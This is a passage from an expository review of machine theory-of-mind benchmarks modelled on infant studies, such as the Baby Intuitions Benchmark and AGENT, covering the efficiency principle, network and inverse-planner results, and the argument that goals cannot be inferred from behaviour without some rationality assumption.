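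Boltzmann choice often works well when the observed agent is efficient. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), people searched for treasure while deciding whether to watch a computer-controlled player who knew where everything was. A model that used Boltzmann choice to interpret this player had a correlation of 0.83 with how long people watched. People watched slightly longer than the model did, and the researchers suggest they were allowing for a mistake in the player's last move.

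Random noise also did well in some tests of limited planners. Three-quarters of the way through, the Boltzmann observer of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ranked the true goal first more often than the limited planner in all four of their games, including by 80% to 74% in the gem maze. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the agents' complete routes to decide which states it should evaluate. Alanqary and colleagues also found that models with only action noise matched people slightly better than the full model when the agent in the maze took a few false steps and corrected itself. In the block game, the Boltzmann observer did well even when the agent made planning mistakes, probably because the agent could undo them in only one or two actions.

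The length of an error therefore matters. Alanqary and colleagues compare someone who takes one step out of the house before turning back for the keys with someone who walks all the way to the bus stop first. If each step has a 5% chance of being a slip, the chance of two wrong steps in a row is 1 in 400, and the chance of ten is about 1 in 10 trillion. An observer that can explain errors only as slips will infer long before the tenth step that the person didn't want the keys.

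## The efficiency principle in benchmarks modelled on infant studies

Before they can talk, infants seem to expect agents to take the shortest available route. Two benchmarks from 2021 turn experiments on this expectation into training data and tests for machines. The agents in both are efficient by design, so a theory-of-mind network trained on them could easily pick up a rationality assumption.

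### A circle that jumps over nothing

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed twelve-month-old infants an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the rectangle. In one ending, the small circle jumped as before, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump.

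Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so in the violation-of-expectation method psychologists show them two endings and compare the looking times. The infants looked longer at the jump even though they had already seen it many times and had never seen the straight approach, so a liking for novelty doesn't explain the result. It seems that they expected the circle to stop jumping once it had no need to. However, looking times only rank the two endings and don't give probabilities, and infants may also look longer for other reasons, such as a new character on the screen.

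Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, explain the result by what they call the principle of rational action. An observer relates an action to its end state and to the physical constraints. The end state explains the action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it under those constraints. A jump over an obstacle meets this condition, but a jump over empty ground does not. The principle also predicts that the circle will go straight once the obstacle is gone. The efficiency principle is the narrower version stated in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), the assumption that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available.

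Infants could use the efficiency principle without any idea of a mind. Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers only to a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire. They think infants begin with the first kind of explanation, but concede that their experiments cannot rule out that infants attribute desires.

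They also suggest how older children keep the assumption of rationality when an action seems to violate it. An action based on a false belief looks unjustified in the real world, but a child who can attribute that belief can see the action as justified in the world as the person imagines it. For the commuter, this means explaining the choice of the long road by ignorance of the short one, as inverse planning does.

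Schachner and Carey (2013) point out that people everywhere also watch dances and rituals, which are hard to explain as efficient ways of getting anything. Moving inefficiently towards a supposed goal is evidence against having that goal. They propose that observers who can't find another explanation take the movements themselves to be the goal. Such an observer would conclude that the commuter likes walking the long road.

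The circle that jumps when there is no obstacle behaves like the habitual commuter. Infants seem to find this surprising, and both benchmarks count it as the wrong answer.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses short videos of simple shapes moving around a 10-by-10 grid, seen from above. Each episode begins with eight familiarization trials, which show how an agent behaves, and ends with a test trial. Most tests pair an expected and an unexpected ending to the same eight familiarization trials. A model is correct if its surprise is lower for the expected ending, so guessing gives 50%. For the networks they tested, Gandhi and colleagues measured surprise as the largest prediction error at any step of the test trial.

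The benchmark has five tasks, with 1,000 pairs for each. They test whether a model expects an agent:

- to prefer an object rather than a place
- to have its own preferences, which other agents need not share
- to settle for another object when its favourite is out of reach
- to fetch a key only when a barrier is in the way
- to move efficiently

In the efficiency task, an agent goes round a barrier to reach an object in all eight familiarization trials. The barrier then disappears or moves. In the expected ending, the agent takes the new shortest path, and in the unexpected one it takes an inefficient path, such as the curved one it took before. In some pairs, the object is closer to the agent in the inefficient ending so that both journeys take the same time. This prevents a model from succeeding merely by rating shorter videos as more expected.

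Gandhi and colleagues made the unexpected endings look more like the familiarization trials so that models relying on visual similarity would fail. This is a sensible control for a test of efficiency, but it also penalises knowledge of habits. A network that had learned from real commuters that most keep to their old route would choose the same ending as a network that only matched pictures, and their benchmark would score both as wrong.

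#### An agent that was inefficient from the start

One part of the efficiency task resembles the revision test, which measures how much contrary behaviour it takes to change a default. During familiarization, an agent moves along the same curved paths as the efficient agent, but with no barrier to avoid. Then it takes another inefficient path. According to Gandhi and colleagues, an observer should be surprised by such a path if the agent was previously efficient, but should have no expectation about an agent that was not.

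A model is scored as correct if it gives a higher surprise score to the efficient agent's detour than to the inefficient agent's. A model that predicts efficient action equally for both agents does no better than chance. But a model that confidently predicts more detours from the inefficient agent can get full marks, even though the intended answer is to have no expectation about that agent. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned the agent's habit from one that has stopped predicting what the agent will do.

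#### The background training

Gandhi and colleagues provide four sets of training episodes:

| What the agent does | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Moves to a single object, past any barriers | 10,000 |
| Repeatedly chooses one of two objects close to its starting point | 10,000 |
| Moves to a nearby object, then another agent takes its place partway through the episode | 4,000 |
| Uses a key to get out of a closed space, then goes to an object | 4,000 |

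All 28,000 episodes have expected endings. The sets are meant to familiarise models with the shapes and rules of the videos, and Gandhi and colleagues allow researchers to add other training or built-in knowledge. They describe no inefficient agent in any of the four sets. A network trained only on these sets therefore has no examples like the eight needless detours in the test, and its training doesn't determine what it should predict after them.

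### AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses three-dimensional animations in which a sphere, cone or cube moves among walls, ramps, platforms and gaps. A model receives one or more familiarization videos and then rates how surprising a test video is. The test videos cover four scenarios, each based on infant experiments.

| Scenario | Familiarization | Expected ending | Surprising ending |
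|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | The agent goes to one of two objects | It goes to the same object again | It goes to the other object |
| Action efficiency | It gets past an obstacle to reach an object | It takes an easier path once one is available | It repeats the old path |
| Unobserved constraints | It takes a curved path partly hidden by a screen | The screen falls and reveals an obstacle that required the curve | The screen falls and reveals no such obstacle |
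| Cost-reward trade-offs | It overcomes a harder obstacle for one object than for another | It chooses the object it worked harder for | It chooses the other object |

The action efficiency scenario has several variants to rule out shortcuts. The obstacle may disappear, become smaller, move out of the way, or gain a door or bridge. In one variant, the surprising ending shows the agent passing straight through a wall, so a model can't succeed by always predicting the straightest path.

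In the last two scenarios, the observer should infer something hidden by assuming that the agent acts efficiently. When the agent jumps behind the screen, the observer should infer an obstacle there. If the agent jumped out of habit, that inference would be wrong. In the trade-off scenario, the observer should infer how much the agent values an object from how much effort it accepts. If the commuter's long walks appeared in such a test, the same reasoning would suggest that the commuter likes the café unusually strongly.

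#### Routes written by hand

Shu and colleagues produced the agents' movements by writing rules instead of using a planner. The rules specify points along the route and a way of getting to each one, such as walking, jumping or climbing, depending on the type and size of the obstacle. The researchers also made the agent look around at the start and face forward as it moved. AGENT's agents therefore follow routes that the researchers judged to be efficient, rather than routes that an algorithm found to be optimal, as ToMnet's planning agents do.

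This judgement matters when there is more than one sensible route, such as jumping over a small wall or walking round it. Shu and colleagues also built an inverse planner, which inferred from the videos how much effort each movement took. In some tests it predicted that the agent would walk round a wall when the script made it jump, because it selected an efficient path using the wrong estimates of effort.

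The dataset has 3,360 trials, of which 1,920 are for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. The training and validation trials have only expected endings. If a network is trained on all four scenarios, the agents in its training data therefore always abandon their old path when an easier one becomes available, unlike the habitual commuter.

#### What adults found surprising

To check the labels, Shu and colleagues asked 300 adults to rate a sample of 240 test trials for surprise on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten people rated each trial, and no one saw both endings of the same scene. The average rating was higher for the surprising ending in every pair. Individual raters' scores put the endings in the expected order 91% of the time.

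These ratings are good evidence that the labels match what adults find surprising after watching an efficient agent. They don't show what adults would expect from an agent that had wasted effort throughout familiarization, because AGENT includes no such agent.

### Three ways efficiency enters

The behaviour in both benchmarks is mostly efficient, which affects a network's expectations as described earlier for ToMnet. Both benchmarks also leave unexpected endings out of training and define the correct answer as the efficient one. These last two choices differ in how strong an assumption of efficiency they encourage.

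Suppose that 30% of commuters keep to the long road after a shorter one opens and 70% switch. If the training episodes contained both endings in these proportions, a well-trained network would give switching a probability of 70%. If every episode ended with a switch, a network would learn a probability of nearly 100%. Both networks would pass a test that only requires them to rate staying on the long road as more surprising than switching. A perfect score therefore shows that a network gives the efficient ending the higher probability, but not whether that probability is realistic.

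One reason to omit the unexpected endings from training is that a network given labelled examples of both expected and unexpected endings might learn to recognise the designers' odd endings without learning much about agents. Training on unlabelled examples of both would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide how common each ending should be, and neither benchmark has data on how often real people keep to an old route.

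The correct answers are also close to those of a Boltzmann observer. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built an inverse planner that infers each agent's preferences and its β from the familiarization trials. They describe the benchmark's rule as assuming that agents are efficient "unless evidence suggests otherwise". Their model chose the expected ending in 94.9% to 99.7% of pairs, depending on the test. For pairs with the inefficient agent, the figure was 96.6%.

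The model handles that agent by lowering β, as if the agent's errors were random. But the agent follows the same curved paths as one avoiding a barrier, so its errors may be quite regular. The model can get the right answer without representing this regularity, because the test only requires its surprise to be lower.

### What eleven-month-olds expected

Gandhi and colleagues took the benchmark's expected answers from earlier infant studies, which used different displays. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) later showed 11-month-olds examples of the benchmark's own videos. The infants watched at home over Zoom while an experimenter, who didn't know which video was playing, recorded how long they looked.

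The first experiment had 26 infants and two tasks, with 24 sessions for each task. The infants looked longer when an agent switched to a new object (p = .040) and when a previously efficient agent took an inefficient path (p = .016), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the ending had no effect on looking time. The paper reports F(1, 23) = 2.60 for the second result, which would give a p of about .12. The 2.60 is probably a t value, which would fit the reported p.

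The second experiment was larger and had a preregistered design and analysis. It included 58 infants and 288 sessions, and 32 of the infants completed all six tasks.

| Task | Sessions | Test statistic | p | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent switches to a new object | 48 | F(1, 47) = 4.09 | .049 | Yes |
| New agent or original agent chooses a new object | 49 | F(1, 48) = 3.41 | .071 | No |
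| Agent chooses a new object when the old one is or isn't accessible | 47 | F(1, 46) = 0.02 | .891 | No |
| Efficient agent takes an efficient or inefficient path | 47 | F(1, 46) = 7.72 | .008 | Yes |
| Inefficient agent takes an efficient or inefficient path | 49 | F(1, 48) = 2.51 | .119 | No |
| Agent fetches a tool it no longer needs | 48 | F(1, 47) = 0.03 | .853 | No |

The result for the efficient agent is the strongest of the six and replicates the finding from the first experiment. It shows that the efficiency principle applies even to plain shapes without eyes or limbs, seen from above.

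The result for the inefficient agent is much less clear. The infants didn't look reliably longer at either path, which seems to support the claim that they had no expectation. But Stojnić and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the two efficiency tasks when they compared them directly (F(1, 132) = 0.49, p = .484). So the experiment did not show that infants expect efficiency from an agent that has been inefficient, or that they expect it less from that agent than from an efficient one.

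When they discuss the infants' results, Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the task may have produced a weak expectation of efficiency, or one in only some infants. Later, when they compare infants with networks, they write that infants do expect efficient action from previously inefficient agents. The statistics do not support this stronger claim.

#### Why earlier studies disagree

Earlier experiments don't settle the question. Stojnić and colleagues cite the 1995 study and a 2013 study by Skerry, Carey and Spelke as evidence that infants don't expect a previously inefficient agent to become efficient when an obstacle disappears. They cite a 2017 study by Liu and Spelke as evidence that infants do expect efficiency when a new obstacle appears. But in the benchmark paper, Gandhi and colleagues had cited the same 2017 study as evidence that infants form no expectations about such an agent.

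Both findings could be right. If an obstacle disappears, an agent on an inefficient route can continue along it. If a new obstacle blocks that route, the agent has to do something different and its past behaviour is less informative, so an observer may go back to expecting efficiency by default. Someone who knows the commuter's habit might likewise expect the long road on an ordinary morning, but a sensible alternative if the long road is closed. The benchmark changes both the number and the position of the obstacles, which Stojnić and colleagues suggest may explain the weak result.

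Gandhi and colleagues score a network as failing to reason like an infant if it expects both agents to act efficiently. But the later experiment leaves open the possibility that infants expect this too.

### Is human intuition the right standard?

A defender of these benchmarks could say that they were meant to measure agreement with human intuition, not how people actually behave. Shu and colleagues make part of this case, arguing that a machine has to predict human intuition to interact successfully with people, and that shared expectations help people and machines understand each other. If a robot takes a roundabout route through a warehouse, for example, workers may infer that something is blocking the direct one. What workers find surprising is the right standard for this purpose, because the robot should be able to anticipate their inference even if its route has another cause.

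Human intuition is probably also a fair guide to much of what people do. Csibra and Gergely, in *‘Obsessed with goals’*, argue that interpreting actions as goal-directed helps people to predict what others are doing and to learn from them. An expectation that usually failed would be of little use for either. But an observer who is right about most people can still be consistently wrong about a particular person, such as a commuter they see every morning.

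The defence doesn't cover everything researchers want from the benchmarks. Shu and colleagues also argue that building in human expectations should help machines find better reward and cost functions. For that purpose, accuracy matters as well as agreement with observers. A network that shares people's tendency to overestimate others' rationality, which Liu and colleagues described, may agree with most onlookers and still recommend the wrong road to the commuter.

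Even as a measure of human intuition, the benchmarks are incomplete. Alanqary and colleagues found that people can infer an agent's goal despite some planning mistakes, and people may recognise habits too. A benchmark meant to capture these intuitions would need agents that make repeated mistakes for ordinary reasons. Its designers could then ask adults what the agent will do next and what it wants. The adults who rated AGENT's videos reported only how surprised they were.

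The defence is therefore strong for the limited claim that people expect an efficient agent to stay efficient. It is weaker for the inefficient agent, where the infant evidence conflicts and neither benchmark has adult ratings. Agreement with human intuition is also not enough to justify using a network trained on these benchmarks to infer what real people want.

### Newer benchmarks

*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) extends the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with eight tasks about social behaviour. In two of them, a model should attribute a goal to a shape that moves efficiently on its own, but not to one that moves only after a spinner hits it. Efficient movement is therefore one of the cues that a shape is an agent.

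Other tasks in this benchmark involve more than efficiency. In one, an agent copies the movements of another agent it has approached before, which infants apparently take as a sign that the two belong to the same group. A companion task places an object so that the same movement could also be an efficient way to reach the object, which makes the social explanation less certain. In a false-belief task much like the Sally-Anne test, the agent is expected to search in the wrong place, which is sensible given what it knows.

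Li and colleagues provide twelve background training tasks, again with only expected examples. They liken this to infants' everyday experience, which is unlikely to consist only of efficient action, since infants also see adults forget things, take wrong turns and dance. They do recognise a related problem with Bayesian models, noting that these do well on artificial benchmarks built with similar assumptions but may do poorly in real situations that those assumptions don't capture.

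*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that generate videos. It draws on thirty psychology experiments, fifteen of which are short enough for the main test. One involves reaching round an obstacle and another choosing a suitable tool, so some expectation of effective action remains. The longer experiments, reserved for future video models, include a study by Gergely and colleagues of whether infants copy an adult who touches a lamp with their head. Infants copied this odd action more often when the adult's hands were free, as if they assumed the adult then had a reason for it.

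In this benchmark, a model receives a description of a situation without the outcome and has to generate a video of what happens next. A second AI model then judges the video on five yes-or-no criteria, including whether the behaviour is socially and causally plausible. Peng and colleagues designed this process to work without human annotation, so the standard depends partly on what the judge model rates as plausible. If that model overestimates human rationality, as GPT-4o did with gambles, it could mark down a video of someone making a realistic mistake.

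## What networks trained on efficient agents have been shown to learn

A network trained on efficient agents could learn the principle that agents take the best available route to whatever they want, or just the pattern that a shape on the screen usually moves along a short path to the nearest object. Either would predict a short path in most cases and do well on an ordinary efficiency test. Their predictions differ when a wall blocks the straight line, when the agent wants the farther of two objects, and when the agent needs a key to reach an object. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark and AGENT contain such cases, and researchers have tested several networks on them.

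### Short paths and locked objects

Gandhi and colleagues built three networks modeled on ToMnet. Each condenses the eight familiarization trials into a short list of numbers that describes the agent, then combines this list with the current frame of the test trial. Two of them, the averaging network and the sequence network, predict the agent's next move. The averaging network averages the agent's earlier moves, ignoring their order, while the sequence network processes them in order. The third, the video network, predicts the next frame of the video.

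In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold (2023) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the same background episodes. The table, which also includes the inverse planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, gives the percentage of pairs that each system ranked as the benchmark requires. Guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Averaging network | Sequence network | Video network | Transformer | Inverse planner |
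|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient agent repeats its old path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 98.3 (with next row) | 94.9 |
| Efficient agent, both journeys take equal time | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 98.3 (with row above) | 97.2 |
| Same detour by an efficient or inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 29.5 | 96.6 |
| Agent prefers one object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 99.7 |
| Preferences belong to one agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 99.2 |
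| Favourite object out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 89.8 | 99.7 |
| Key fetched when needed or not needed | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | Not given separately | 99.7 |

The first two rows show a strong expectation of short paths. In some trials the barrier moves and the new shortest path is still curved, so this expectation goes beyond straight lines. When Gandhi and colleagues replaced the shapes with unfamiliar ones, the video network still scored 98.5% and 96.9%. Its scores fell to 66.3% and 75.4% on three-dimensional versions of the videos, probably because paths that run toward or away from the viewer are harder to predict.

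A fourth network, which Gandhi and colleagues trained by offline reinforcement learning, did less well. This method trains a network on recorded behaviour and a reward, in this case based on the agent's distance from the object. The network scored 90.3% when the agent repeated its old path but 45.1% when both journeys took equal time. It may have rated the inefficient ending in the second test as more expected simply because the object starts closer to the agent there.

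When there were two objects, the sequence and video networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer one in about 70% of trials, whichever it had chosen before. These networks therefore failed to learn the agent's preference. Their bias toward the nearer object could be a shallow habit, or it could reflect an assumption that agents act efficiently. An inverse planner that had no idea which object the agent wanted would also favour the nearer one, because it takes less effort to reach.

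The test with the key distinguishes the two better. Under a principle of efficient action, an agent should fetch the key when a barrier surrounds the object, but not when the object is already accessible. The three networks barely distinguished these cases, scoring 47.1% to 62.9%. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the networks using a simple rule that the agent goes straight to the object. They also point out that the barrier surrounds the agent instead of the object in the background training, so the networks had learned what agents do in one layout without learning what the key was for.

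The transformer averaged 92.6% on the key tests, but Hein and Diepold found that it had not learned how the key works either. It usually predicted that the key would disappear at the agent's first step, even when the agent was nowhere near it. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish towards the end of the trial, even though nobody had unlocked it. In training, the key was always next to the agent, and the barrier was always gone by the time the agent reached the object. This is good evidence that the transformer had learned a shallow regularity, and its score alone would not have shown this.

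### Through the wall

Shu and colleagues tested ToMnet-G, an extended version of ToMnet, on AGENT and compared it with an inverse planner that has a built-in physics engine. ToMnet-G gets the type, position, size and colour of everything in the scene directly from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its mistakes. It predicts the agent's whole path, and its surprise score is the distance between the predicted and actual paths.

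After training on every type of trial, ToMnet-G ranked 90% of the pairs correctly, close to the 91% for individual human raters. The inverse planner ranked 96% correctly. Shu and colleagues then trained a separate ToMnet-G for each scenario, leaving out one type of trial at a time and testing on that type. ToMnet-G fell to 65%, while the planner fell only to 94%. When they left out one whole scenario at a time, ToMnet-G scored 71% and the planner 94%.

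The action efficiency scenario shows where the network went wrong.

| Type of trial | ToMnet-G, trained on all types | ToMnet-G, this type left out | ToMnet-G, whole scenario left out | Inverse planner, this type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle removed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Obstacle moved out of the way | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Smaller obstacle | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
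| Obstacle gains a door or bridge | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Surprising path goes through a wall | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The 0.05 means that in 95% of pairs the network gave a lower surprise rating to an agent passing through a solid wall than to one getting past it properly. The four types of trial it had trained on all show an agent taking an easier path once an obstacle shrinks, moves, opens or disappears. The network had apparently learned to predict the straighter path, and those trials never penalised it for predicting a path through a wall.

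Still, this failure is more about physics than about rationality, since even a commuter acting out of habit doesn't walk through walls. A network could in theory have learned that agents take the best available route without having learned which routes are available. The inverse planner could identify the available routes because its programmers had given it a physics engine, so its perfect score doesn't show that it learned more from the same examples.

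The 0.35 in the third column is harder to excuse, because that network had trained on the other three scenarios, where agents also act efficiently and sometimes cross open ground. A principle learned from those scenarios should still apply when an obstacle is removed, but the network's surprise was usually lower when the agent repeated its old detour than when it took the direct path. The same reliance on the old path may explain why this network did much better with the wall.

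Shu and colleagues found another shortcut in the trials on preferences. In two types of trial, the agent always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle, and ToMnet-G scored 1.00 on both. In the two types without this cue, it scored 0.57 and 0.67. The inverse planner tended to do worse on the same types of trial as people did, with a correlation of 0.55, while ToMnet-G's correlation with people was 0.06.

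The results on AGENT therefore support the shallow reading, at least for a network with this much training. Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on AGENT alone is not enough to pass. More varied training might produce something closer to a principle. The networks tested on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark are also small by current standards, so their results do not show what a much larger network would learn from the same agents. Hein and Diepold's transformer, for example, has about 772,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

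### After eight needless detours

The revision test uses the pairs in which an efficient agent and an inefficient agent both take a detour at the end. The video network gave the efficient agent's detour the higher surprise score in 50.1% of pairs, which is about chance, and the sequence network did little better at 56.5%. The averaging network did so in 73.8% of pairs. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the networks over-generalised the efficiency principle by applying it to agents that had already broken it.

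The scores do not quite establish this, because both endings in these pairs are detours. A network whose surprise at a detour is 5 after either history would score 50%, regardless of its surprise at a short path by the inefficient agent. If that surprise would be 1, the network predicts efficient behaviour from every agent. If it would be 6, the network rates another detour as slightly more likely but predicts this agent badly whichever path it takes.

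Stojnić and colleagues tested networks of the same three designs on the videos they had shown to infants. They showed each network an inefficient agent that then took either a short path or another detour. They report that the networks predicted efficient action only from agents that had acted efficiently before. In an earlier draft, they report more specifically that the short path fit the networks' predictions less well than the detour, because the networks had predicted that the agent would stay inefficient.

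This contradicts the claim of over-generalisation. The averaging network may have passed the revision test, since it also beat chance on the earlier pairs. The video network's apparent pass is harder to interpret. If its prediction error is the same for a detour after either history, and even larger for an inefficient agent's short path, it has probably not learned that this agent takes detours. It may instead make large errors about any agent unlike those it trained on. Stojnić and colleagues trained new copies of the networks, which could also account for some of the difference.

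The networks' expectations did not match those of infants. Stojnić and colleagues measured the distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants' looking times across the six tasks, and found distances from 0.297 to 0.492. A dummy model that was equally surprised by every ending was closer to the infants, with a distance of 0.143.

The transformer's result was the opposite of the averaging network's. In about 70% of pairs, its prediction error was larger for the inefficient agent's detour than for the efficient agent's. Hein and Diepold found that its lowest layers, which process the familiarization trials, responded differently to the two agents, but the difference almost disappeared in the higher layers. The network therefore treated both agents as efficient, and they attribute its slightly larger error on the inefficient one to the absence of such agents from training.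 This is the best evidence in either benchmark that a default expectation of efficiency acquired in training can persist despite contrary behaviour. However, the default concerns paths, and the same network's trouble with keys suggests that it doesn't reflect a general principle.

Neither benchmark tests which preferences a network attributes to an agent. A network that predicts short paths for everyone would wrongly predict that the habitual commuter will take the short road tomorrow, but it would not necessarily attribute a love of trees to the commuter. The second error requires a representation of what the commuter wants, and a measure of surprise cannot show whether the network has a mistaken representation of this kind.

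### How an inverse planner learns that an agent is inefficient

The inverse planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ranked nearly all the pairs of detours correctly. It is a hierarchical Bayesian model that infers both the object the agent is heading for in each trial and the agent's lasting traits across trials. These traits are how strongly the agent prefers each object and how efficient it is. Efficiency is β in the Boltzmann formula, and the model allows five values between 0.2 and 0.8.

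To see how the learning works, suppose that β can only be 0.2 or 0.8, the lowest and highest values, and that at one point in each trial the agent chooses between a good step and a step that makes the journey longer by 2. With β = 0.8 it takes the worse step 17% of the time, and with β = 0.2 it does so 40% of the time. Each worse step multiplies the odds in favour of β = 0.2 by about 2.4. If the two values start out equally likely, eight worse steps put the odds at more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of β = 0.2, while eight good steps put them at 14 to 1 in favour of β = 0.8.

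Now both agents take a detour with four worse steps. The probability of β = 0.8 drops from 93% to 30% for the efficient agent but barely changes for the inefficient one, because the model had already given the low value a probability close to 1. The full model counts shifts in its probabilities for β as surprise, along with shifts in its probabilities for the agent's goal and movements that it explains poorly. It converts each of the three into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the results.

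The comparison with the networks is uneven. The model receives exact grid positions instead of video, and its programmers wrote in the effects of keys and barriers and a rule that agents give up on objects they cannot reach. They also tuned its plausibility scores on 220 artificial episodes that included implausible endings, which the benchmark's own training episodes lack. The model's success shows that a rationality assumption with an adjustable β is enough to pass, but not that a network needs one.

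Even at β = 0.2, the model assigns a 60% probability to the good step. It can update its estimate of how reliable an agent is, but not its prediction of which mistake the agent will make.

People seem to do more than this. *Beyond rationality* reports that observers quickly learn an agent's peculiar movements and discount them when they work out its goal. Whether they explained a superfluous movement by a goal depended on how efficient it was for that agent, not on how efficient the path was in itself. Such an observer would not infer from the commuter's usual detour that the commuter loves trees.

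### Unused history or narrow training

The networks may fail to revise because they make poor use of what they have seen an agent do, rather than because they were trained on efficient agents. Gandhi and colleagues note that only one of the four background training tasks, the one about preferences, requires a network to take the familiarization trials into account. In the others, a network can predict the agent's movements from the current scene alone.

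The sequence and video networks fit this objection, since they were at chance on preferences and close to chance on inefficient agents. The averaging network used the history, but badly. It scored 26.3% on preferences, far below chance, because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place instead of the same object. It also distinguished the inefficient agent best, as one would expect if the main difficulty were using the history.

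The transformer is a counterexample. Its 82.1% score on preferences shows that it could carry information from one trial to another, but it still failed to revise its expectation of efficiency. When Hein and Diepold removed small parts of the familiarization video, they found that the network relied mostly on the agent's first or last step. In 52.6% of cases, the most important part came from the last two frames, where the agent reaches its object. Those frames are enough to learn which object an agent likes, but not whether it took an efficient route.

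This makes the objection partly compatible with inheritance. If every training agent is efficient, the efficiency of an agent's past routes doesn't help predict its next one, so training doesn't reward a network for tracking it. The network may therefore ignore this part of the history because of the agents it learned from. But a network whose design prevents it from extracting the shape of a route would fail in the same way after any training, so an experiment is needed to tell the two causes apart.

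A suitable experiment would train the same network on three populations, with equal numbers of episodes and the same maps:

- efficient agents only, as in the existing benchmarks
- efficient agents that each have a side, so that when two routes are equally short, one agent always goes left and another always goes right
- the first population with some agents added that repeatedly take needless detours

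The second population controls for weak use of history. All its agents are efficient, but a network has to use the shape of an agent's earlier routes to predict the next one. If the network cannot learn an agent's side, the objection is right and the design is at fault. If it learns the side but still predicts short paths after eight detours, while a network trained on the third population revises its predictions, the lack of inefficient agents in training is the more likely cause.

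Eight trials should be plenty for the third network. Suppose 1% of its training agents are detour-takers, which take a detour on 90% of trips, while the other agents take one on only 1% of trips. By Bayes' rule, a well-trained network should predict another detour with 43% probability after one detour and 89% after two. The tester would have to measure the probabilities the network gives to the short path and the old detour, instead of only comparing its surprise at the two agents' detours.

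## Whether goals can be attributed without assuming some rationality

A measure of surprise shows which actions a network predicts, but not which goal it attributes to the agent. Behaviour depends both on what an agent wants and on how it turns wants into actions, and an observer sees only the combined result. Better experiments can't remove this problem. Critics object that theory-of-mind networks inherit a rationality assumption from their training agents, but defenders can reply that no person or machine can infer an agent's goals from behaviour alone without some assumption of this kind.

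### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a general argument for this reply in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the observer knows how the world works and knows a person's whole policy π, so watching the person for longer can't teach it anything. The observer only has to split π into a reward function R and the planner p that turned R into π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

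Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that makes the two compatible, meaning that p(R) = π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Someone with this planner would walk to the café whether they loved coffee or hated it.

Planners that respond to their reward have the same problem as planners that ignore it. Suppose a commuter can take only the long road or the short road, and always takes the long one. Each row of the table explains this behaviour.

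| How the commuter chooses | Value of the long road | Value of the short road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the road with the higher value | 1 | 0 | Long |
| Takes the road with the lower value | −1 | 0 | Long |
| Takes the long road regardless | 0 | 1 | Long |

The first commuter likes the long road. The second dislikes it but always chooses the option they like least. The third takes it out of habit, though they would be better off on the short road.

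The first two commuters behave identically because both their rewards and their planners are opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any pair compatible with the observed behavior gives another compatible pair. Noise doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because exp(βQ) equals exp((−β)(−Q)), so a Boltzmann agent with β = 2 takes each road exactly as often as an agent with the opposite values and β = −2.

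Some rival explanations make different predictions when the situation changes, as love of trees and habit do when someone cuts the trees down. But the maximiser and the minimiser behave identically after any change. If losing the trees lowers the long road's value by 4 to −3 for the maximiser, and raises it by 4 to 3 for the minimiser, both switch to the short road, which is still worth 0. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, evidence can never change the relative probability of two explanations that always make the same predictions.

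This matters when the observer tries to help. Suppose it has to drive the commuter along one of the roads, and the commuter values one at 1 and the other at −1. Picking the wrong road loses 2, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average, whichever road the commuter prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that the observer can't guarantee a smaller loss. Whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

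### Why simplicity does not settle it

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference isn't enough to identify an agent's goals. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

They first show that no compatible planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a program for the pair needs only a few more instructions to run the planner on the reward and produce the policy.

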